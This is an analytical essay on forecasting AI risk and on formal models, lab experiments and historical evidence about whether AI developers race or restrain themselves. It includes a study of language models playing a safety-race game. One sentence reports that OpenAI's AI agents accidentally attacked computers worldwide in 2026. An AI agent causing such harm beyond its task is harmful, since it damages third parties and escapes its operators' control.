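Popper thought governments should respond to ignorance about the future with what he called piecemeal social engineering, which means pursuing one specific goal at a time, watching for unintended effects and correcting them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend building resilience, which is a society's capacity to deal with harm.

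Resilience suits an unpredictable technology because many defences work even when nobody knows where an attack will come from. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a terrorist whether they learned biology from a chatbot or a textbook. A policy that keeps powerful AI in a few hands relies on one barrier, and can fail suddenly if somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that restricting access would delay the spread of similar capabilities by at most a few months. They admit that governments have neglected resilience. It requires many agencies to work together for years, whereas a president acting alone can order restrictions on a handful of companies.

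Much of this programme would be worthwhile at almost any level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government among the measures that would help however AI develops. But they also want governments to promote competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend doing it cautiously. That recommendation makes sense only if they consider the danger from superintelligence small enough to accept, so their programme also relies on an estimate of the risk, though they don't state it.

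Both Popper's approach and theirs assume that society will survive its mistakes and can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this holds for superintelligence. Anyone unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right has a reason to want some protection against the first mistake as well as a good way to recover from it.

### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it helps make it true. If enough people hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast is self-defeating if announcing it helps make it false, as when a radio station warns of a traffic jam and drivers take another road. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

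This influence makes forecasting harder but not always impossible. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast frightens companies into lowering it by half a point. If *f* is the published figure, the true chance becomes 0.4 − 0.5*f*. Someone who publishes 40% lowers the true chance to 20% and looks alarmist. To be accurate, the forecaster needs a figure that will still be right after people have read it:

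$$f = 0.4 - 0.5f, \qquad f \approx 0.27$$

If the true chance of an event has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will still be correct after people react to it. Finding that forecast requires knowing how they will react, and nobody knows that for a warning about AI.

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, any of several incompatible forecasts may come true if people believe it. In one version of the NovaMind and Chronos game, two careful companies get 3 each, a company that is careful alone gets 0, and a company that hurries gets 2 whatever its rival does. If NovaMind thinks that Chronos will hurry with probability *q*, being careful is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average, so NovaMind should be careful if *q* is below one-third. A pundit who persuades NovaMind that *q* is 40% instead of 20% gives it a reason to hurry. If Chronos reasons in the same way, both companies will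 hurry and the pundit will turn out to be right.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a pundit who talks of a race would make no difference, because each competitor does better by hurrying, whatever the others do. People who blame such talk for causing the race therefore assume that the competitors could restrain themselves if they trusted one another. Talk might also change the payoffs, for example by persuading voters to punish any politician who lets another country get ahead.

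### Whether talk of a race causes one

Researchers raised this worry well before the current generation of AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of an AI race and of describing AI development as one, including encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and increasing the risk of conflict. They also explored ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that talk of an AI arms race misrepresented the risks and was creating new ones. It quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and noted that more than a dozen governments had since announced national AI plans.

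*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes one way such stories could sustain themselves. It cites a comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. According to that comparison, governments then become locked in because they need returns on their investments and have promises to keep. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that people who expect doom and people who expect abundance both tend to treat the path of AI as fixed, which narrows the policies that governments consider.

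This evidence is suggestive at best. Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse one text from each of three camps, which can show how people talk but not what the talk causes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy. If companies and states were already competing, we would expect to hear more about a race even if the talk had no effect on them. To separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the incentives, researchers would need cases where the talk changed and the incentives did not.

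It also matters whether talk of a race is accurate, since a false belief about a rival is easier to correct than a real conflict of interest. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is mostly wrong that countries are racing to neglect safety. They argued in 2025 that ordinary AI accidents, much like accidents at nuclear power stations, do most of their harm in the country that allows them. There was an arms race over nuclear weapons but none over nuclear power, where accidents turned the public against the industry. They also noted that American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024, despite the talk about beating China.

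The comparison with nuclear power works for a faulty medical program or a bad hiring tool. It does not cover military AI or cyberattacks on other countries, which Narayanan and Kapoor set aside in that part of their argument. It also works less well for AI agents that can accidentally attack computers anywhere in the world, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The argument is about how countries *use* AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that talk of a race between America and China has concentrated on building better models, where the pressure to compete could still be real.

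### Scoring a warning that worked

A warning that prevents an accident can look like a bad forecast. Suppose Ada warns that there is a 40% chance of a serious AI accident within two years, and Ben says 5%. Ada's figure alarms the government, which requires independent tests, and no accident happens. Ada's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.0025, so Ben looks much better, even if Ada was right about what would have happened without the tests.

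Ada could protect herself by making two forecasts, 40% without tests and 10% with them. A judge would then score only the second, although the first was the one that persuaded the government to act. If the chance of an accident with tests really is 10%, then over many similar cases forecasts of 10% will average a score of 0.0900 and Ben's forecasts of 5% will average 0.0925. Lower scores are better, so Ada eventually wins, but the gap is so small that it would take a great many cases to notice.

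Another comment on the 2024 essay illustrates this problem with an asteroid. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by estimating whether the asteroid would hit if people left it alone. AI has no such natural baseline, because it exists only through what people do, and companies work to make it reliable so that they can sell it.

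If some places adopted a safety rule and others did not, a judge could score both of Ada's forecasts. But the places might differ in other ways, and if a company sells the same model everywhere, a test in one country protects the others too.

Pessimists can also abuse this argument, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, they can claim that their warning prevented it. This claim is credible only if the forecaster said beforehand which measures would reduce the risk and by roughly how much, and someone then took those measures. Those who called for a slowdown in 2026 would do well to record these estimates now, in case companies do slow down.

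### How much of the future is out of reach

Hardly anyone believes that no forecast about society is possible. Popper comes closest, but his argument leaves room for conditional predictions. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024) claims to have no clue what is coming but rejects the idea that all futures are equally possible. In boyd's view, a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, much as a bridge between two cities changes how people live in both without determining what they will do.

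A more common view is that people can forecast directions but not particular events. Noah Smith takes this view in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Smith does not know whether AI will improve itself in a sudden burst, but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that technical progress is more predictable than its social effects, and that those effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess". They cite people's attachments to AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, which surprised most observers.

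But Narayanan does forecast the pace of change. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations take so long to adapt to it. It has become less clear how far this forecast depends on the course of AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, though he is not very worried about the possibility. This is a large exception, since it covers the case that many pessimists fear most.

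Narayanan and Kapoor hold that forecasts of extinction are possible in principle but not good enough to guide policy. They say this could change, but they do not expect it to soon. Ramez Naam is more optimistic about forecasting self-improvement. He estimates that the process by which AI helps build better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says we need better data.

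Better data would help most if the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment as the same kind of risk, one that research might show to be zero. Research might also show the opposite. The astronomers knew what to measure and had seven years to do it, but AI researchers still disagree about what to measure and do not know how long they have.

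## When models and experiments predict a race, and when they predict restraint

The claim that competitors take more risk than they would jointly choose is easier to study than the risk of extinction, because studying it doesn't require knowing what advanced AI will be like. An economist can write down what each competitor gains from speed and loses in a disaster, work out the equilibrium, and change one assumption to see whether the result still holds. Other researchers have paid people to play through such a race.

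The payoff table for NovaMind and Chronos used assumed numbers. Richer models derive them from quantities that are measurable in principle, such as how likely a disaster is, how much a rival's progress harms a company, and how soon each company learns what the other is doing. Their predictions range from full precautions to a race that continues however great the danger.

### Cutting corners to finish first

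Most later work refers back to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

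A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a more dangerous AI. The gain and the loss balance when

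$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

Every team in the model takes full precautions if μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is at least as large as the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Raising μ to 2 makes both teams completely safe. If five teams enter that second race, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Racing therefore does not always make people reckless, even in a model that economists often cite to show that it does.

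The most surprising result concerns information. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity, skill matters a lot** (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity, skill matters little** (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.2. If the leader's safety were above 0.2, the runner-up could cut its own precautions enough to win and still have some chance that its AI works, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.2, and four in five such races end in disaster.

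Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, merging teams and favouring research methods in which cutting corners gains little. In their model, however, teams cannot choose to wait, and they cannot react to what a rival does. Somebody always builds the AI, and the model covers only how carefully they do it.

### Two companies that can watch each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let companies react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible), and their capabilities grow accordingly. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. While the leading firm is at or below the threshold, nothing can go wrong. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. If *A*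 is a firm's own capability and *B* is its rival's, the firm earns profits at the rate

$$e^{aA-bB}, \qquad a>b>0$$

A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both firms gain if they advance together.

The simplest case has a constant hazard *h* whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed *g*, there is no danger and profits grow at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*). If both race, profits grow faster, at *a* − *b*, but may stop at any moment. With a discount rate *r*, the two futures are worth the following multiples of today's annual profit:

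$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(a-b)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r+h-(a-b)}$$

Both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). For *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the threshold is a hazard of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year.

This is a joint preference, and it does not show that either firm would slow down. NovaMind and Chronos also both preferred mutual care, and still hurried. The same thing can happen here. Take a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, and suppose that each firm had to fix its speed for ever at the start. A firm's payoffs would then be:

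| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 5 | 2 |
| **Firm races** | 10 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the firms had to fix their speeds, both would race and get 4. But in the model, each firm can pace for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other breaks away. If the rival responds at once, a firm that breaks away gets 4 instead of 10, less than the 5 it would get by continuing to pace. The threat to race forever is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that will always race.

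To find out when pacing or racing is an equilibrium, Fudenberg and Koh have to check every possible change of strategy. They find two cutoffs, which for the numbers above are 0.1 and 0.25:

| Hazard above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 0.1 to (1 − *g*)*a* = 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

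The lower cutoff is also the point at which both firms prefer pacing. At the upper cutoff, a leading firm would slow down even against a rival that never does. A leader that slows from 1 to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of growth but avoids the hazard while it stays ahead. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*b*, so the range where either pattern is possible exists only because rivals hurt each other's profits.

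Faster safety research makes restraint easier because it shortens the wait. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. But firms already well above the threshold may not be willing to wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level benefit from pausing only if safety will catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they do better to race, because they would also be exposed to the danger during the pause.

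### What several equilibria do to a forecast

If the hazard is 0.15, a forecaster who knows every number in this example and knows that both firms are perfectly rational still cannot say whether they will race. Racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can base their choices on everything that has happened so far. They prove that in some cases, including the one with a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. But taking turns would expose everyone else to a danger that pacing avoids.

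The effect of an agreement to slow down therefore depends heavily on the hazard. Below 0.1, neither firm would want to keep the agreement. Between 0.1 and 0.25, it could move both firms from one equilibrium to the other without changing the payoffs. Above 0.25, the firms have much less need of it.

These cutoffs are very high for anyone who doesn't share in the firms' profits. At a hazard of 0.09, both firms prefer racing to joint pacing, although ten years above the threshold would carry a 59% chance of disaster. The claim about caution is therefore false in this case. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the wider harm would pace more readily.

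The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Real companies disagree about it, and a company that puts the risk at 1% a year has little reason to match the restraint of one that puts it at 20%.

### Three kinds of openness

Companies use their best models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of a breakthrough late. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival is still pacing itself, and it keeps the resulting lead after the rival finds out.

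In the example with a hazard of 0.15, their formula implies that pacing is possible with delays of up to about 22 months. If the hazard is 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the delay can be at most four months. Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the upper one, whatever the delay. They suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by working inside a company and tracking its research, as the evaluation group METR has done.

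This result looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found because the two models give competitors different information. Teams in the older model learn how strong everyone is before they choose anything, so they can use that information only to decide whether to gamble. Firms in the newer model learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond, which makes a promise enforceable.

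Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. A transparency law could therefore ease a race or worsen it, depending on whether it reveals who is ahead, how fast each company is moving, or how to build the models.

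### When a bigger disaster does not deter

Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down if the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players are each able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, and otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

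$$\text{Leader: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The disaster term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it drops out, and each player prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. If π = 0.5, *V* = 10, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 10. Both therefore want to deploy first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

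Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from *V* = 2, where leading becomes better than following, to *V* = 22, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the region runs from 2 to 202. A worse disaster does not deter the players, and it makes the race more irrational for them jointly.

Fear of disaster can even make the players race faster. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Each then believes that leading cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 when *D* is 20. Since deploying lowers its payoff by only 1, each player would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. A worse disaster gives each player a stronger reason to lead, even though they can't both be right that their own AGI is safer.

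The algebra is correct, but the result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. Under that assumption, waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster, so the size of the disaster, *D*, is not a reason to wait. If there is some chance that neither player deploys, or that they deploy later with a safer system, then waiting does reduce the danger and *D* affects the decision. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, but he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment, so the comparison leaves out this benefit of waiting.

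Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players decide whether to start a race, while his are already in one and take the rival's acceleration as given. His model is therefore a plausible account of the last few days of a race between enemies who cannot communicate, but a poor guide to a race that may last for years and in which each side can see whether the other is slowing down.

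Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race. His formulas support this only in part. An accident that lowered everyone's estimate of π from 50% to 10% would raise the value AGI must have for leading to be worthwhile from 2 to 10. Players who expected AGI to be worth thousands would carry on, but those who expected it to be worth less than 10 would stop. Sharing the prize would also encourage restraint. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 48% of the value, though that is a large share for the winner to give up.

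### How strong the prize has to be

Gan tries to estimate how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition for a commercial prize. Gan considers three laboratories that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, as AI goes from automating its own programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. A laboratory that reaches that point earlier has better odds of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

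When the laboratories race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish the period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they are not evidence that laboratories race. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend 50% on research. The common rule leaves just 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is nearly a ban. The share is that low partly because the calculation ignores what customers would gain from better AI.

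At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Without a contest for the prize, the laboratories would accept a delay for any reduction above 0.0075. In the model, only the prize can make them race anyway. For them to race that hard, a one-year lead over a rival has to multiply a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes the laboratories choose that speed in equilibrium.

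A laboratory hurries both to win the prize and because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize depends on which of these causes is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% in the case where the racing risk is 25%.

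One laboratory slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a rule for all three. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce their research shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not last. But each laboratory in this model chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if another cheats. That threat sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Gan lists its absence among the limits of his results.

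### States that are catching up

States and companies may differ in how much they fear a rival's success. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose technical knowledge grows by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it can choose a powerful version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states, or a weaker version that it understands better.

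A state that is far behind has little to gain by cutting corners, since it would probably lose anyway. One that is only moderately hostile does not want to win badly enough to take the risk. The danger comes from a hostile state that is close behind and can win only by cutting corners. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls, whereas in the other cases catching up raises it. Holding a rival back could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind the rival stays and how hostile it is.

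In this model, greater enmity never reduces the risk, but better safety can increase it, because a state may deploy a more powerful version of a technology that it would previously have thought too risky, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Stafford and colleagues find that this added risk can outweigh the safety improvement until the technology is already fairly safe. Gan's laboratories also respond to higher safety requirements by spending more on capability research. If each has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. The same safety spending under a common rule would reduce it to 4%.

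### Where the models part ways

The models disagree mainly about what a competitor can do once it sees, or fears, what its rival is doing:

| Model | What competitors can do about one another | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, because everyone chooses a safety level once | Caution falls with enmity and, in most cases, with more teams |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Change speed as soon as a rival's progress is visible | A race at low hazard, either pattern at intermediate hazard, pacing at high hazard |
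| Tan | Deploy first or lose | A race, however bad the disaster |
| Gan | Nothing, because each laboratory keeps one research share throughout | A race, unless a rule binds everyone or all findings are public |
| Stafford and colleagues | Wait for a safer version or gamble on a powerful one | A hostile state close behind gambles |

The studies also differ in how much danger one competitor can remove by slowing down. In Tan's model it can remove none. Each of Gan's three laboratories can remove a third. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm can remove all of it for as long as it stays in front. The more danger a competitor can remove by itself, the more likely it is to slow down.

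A country could go from fitting one model to fitting another without anyone changing their goals. Two companies with independent evaluators in each other's laboratories roughly resemble the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the evaluators leave and each company begins to suspect the other is about to deploy something decisive, the companies become much more like the players in Tan's model.

### People in a small race

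These results all assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each took the role of a company and played against another participant.

In every round, each player chose a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on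 the group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs suggest why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race, a player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. The rival has the same incentive, and two players who both repeatedly play unsafe can end up with very little.

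After these predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose the unsafe move more often, which gave the paper its title, but this result is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, and the effect was statistically significant only if the analysis accounted for a player's first move. The pattern did not appear after a player's own unsafe move, when the player in front was, if anything, a little more likely to be unsafe again.

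The finding about lagging players fits Stafford and colleagues' account of a rival close behind, but the researchers noticed it only after their main prediction had failed, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. The imitation result is more interesting for forecasters because, if players copy each other, the same incentives can lead one pair into a spiral of unsafe moves and keep another pair safe, depending on how each pair happens to start.

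Simple theory predicted the players' choices poorly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evolutionary model that Domingos and Han used, in which strategies that earn more become more common. At its standard setting, the model implies unsafe moves 99% of the time in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. Domingos and Han matched the players' choices much more closely by adding a lot of random behaviour to the model, but they chose the amount after seeing the data.

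### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play this game, with each model playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves varied enormously:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

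Every model faced the same payoffs, so the incentives cannot explain why one was nearly always safe and another nearly always unsafe. A model whose average was close to the human one did not necessarily play like a person. The researchers classified the games using eleven patterns of play, and people produced all eleven, while most models produced only a few. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

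Describing a company's executive in the instructions as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, also raised the share of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rate did not rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs changed with that number too, so this is not a clean test of the theory that more competitors means more danger.

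Some models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly on only one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. A model like that can make sensible-looking moves without any strategy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that results depend on the players and the description of the game than it is of what a capable AI adviser would tell a company to do.

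### What small games leave out

Neither experiment can show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. To test this, researchers would need a second group with the same choices and the same prize for reaching a certain distance, but no rival.

A setback in the experiments also harmed only the winner, who lost a few pounds, whereas in all the theoretical models a disaster hurts everyone. The experiments therefore do not test Tan's claim that a shared disaster fails to deter racing. Researchers could easily test it by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, although they could not make players fear for their lives.

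Besides playing for small stakes, the participants were strangers who could not talk, sign an agreement or meet again. A company has a board, regulators, customers who remember its accidents and employees who may resign, and it faces the same few rivals for years. Some of these conditions would make restraint easier than in the laboratory, but others could make it harder, since a manager competing for an investor's money has much more to lose than a participant who risked £2.

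### Evidence that would choose between the models

Seeing companies race would provide little evidence for one model over another. Companies race in Tan's model and in Gan's, and in Fudenberg and Koh's they race if the hazard is low or if they have settled into the worse of two equilibria. The models differ more in what they predict when conditions change.

The best test of these predictions would be a leading company slowing down for its own reasons, such as a failed safety test. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, rivals catch up and then slow down too. Gan's example implies that they slow down somewhat but keep racing, and in Tan's model they have no reason to slow down at all. Observers would have to follow the rivals long enough to tell whether they were only catching up or intended to overtake.

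Better monitoring would provide another test. If outside evaluators reported on companies' unreleased models and the companies then slowed down, that would suggest they had been stuck in a race they did not want. If the companies did not slow down, it might be because they think the hazard is too low to justify it. Gan has already forecast that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow them, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit their speed.

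Researchers could also measure the prize directly from sales records, which would show how much business a company gains by releasing a better model months before its rivals and how much it keeps once they catch up. If customers switch back quickly, the contest is weaker than Gan assumes and very far from Tan's case in which the winner takes everything. The prize that governments have in mind, a lasting military advantage, can't be measured this way until someone has won it.

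One could check the claim about lagging competitors by comparing how long companies test their AI models when they are in front, close behind and far behind. Stafford and colleagues' model implies that hostile rivals close behind should run the shortest tests. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everybody knows everything, the leader should also shorten its tests as the gap narrows. Release dates alone would not be enough, since a company may release a model early simply because it finished early. Researchers would need to know when each model was ready for testing, which tests the company had planned, and which it skipped.

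## What happened in earlier arms races and with technologies people held back

Governments in past arms races had their countries at stake, far more than the couple of pounds that players risked in Domingos and Han's experiment. Anyone reasoning from race dynamics at the time would have expected rivals to keep arming and attempts at restraint to fail. Researchers can't rerun history with one thing changed, but they can count how often these expectations came true.

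### From an arms race to a war

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson put the reasoning into equations. Let *x* and *y* be the military spending of two rival countries that behave alike:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=kx-ay+g$$

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and *g* is its standing grievance against the other. If *a* is larger than *k*, each country's spending settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). With *g* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.6, that is 10. If *a* is 0.4 instead, spending grows without limit.

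Richardson's equations describe only how countries arm. He took unlimited growth in arms to mean war, and a critic objected that bankruptcy would be a more natural reading, but the equations imply neither. Richardson also noted that historians mention an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) tested whether arms races were linked to war, using 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' growth rates. A high product counted as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

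These figures depend heavily on how Wallace coded the cases. The product can be high when only one side is arming fast. For example, growth of 20% and 2% scores higher than growth of 6% on both sides. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so a war between two alliances of three countries can supply nine confirmations of the theory. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan, which went to war in August 1945, when the world war was nearly over.

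In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) tried to reproduce the result for major powers between 1816 and 1970. With different coding, only 25% of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) combined several measures of an arms race with several lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and leaving out the controversial pairs of countries from the world wars made little difference.

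Diehl and Sample each ran more than one test. These are the counts from Wallace's study and from one test in each of the others:

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

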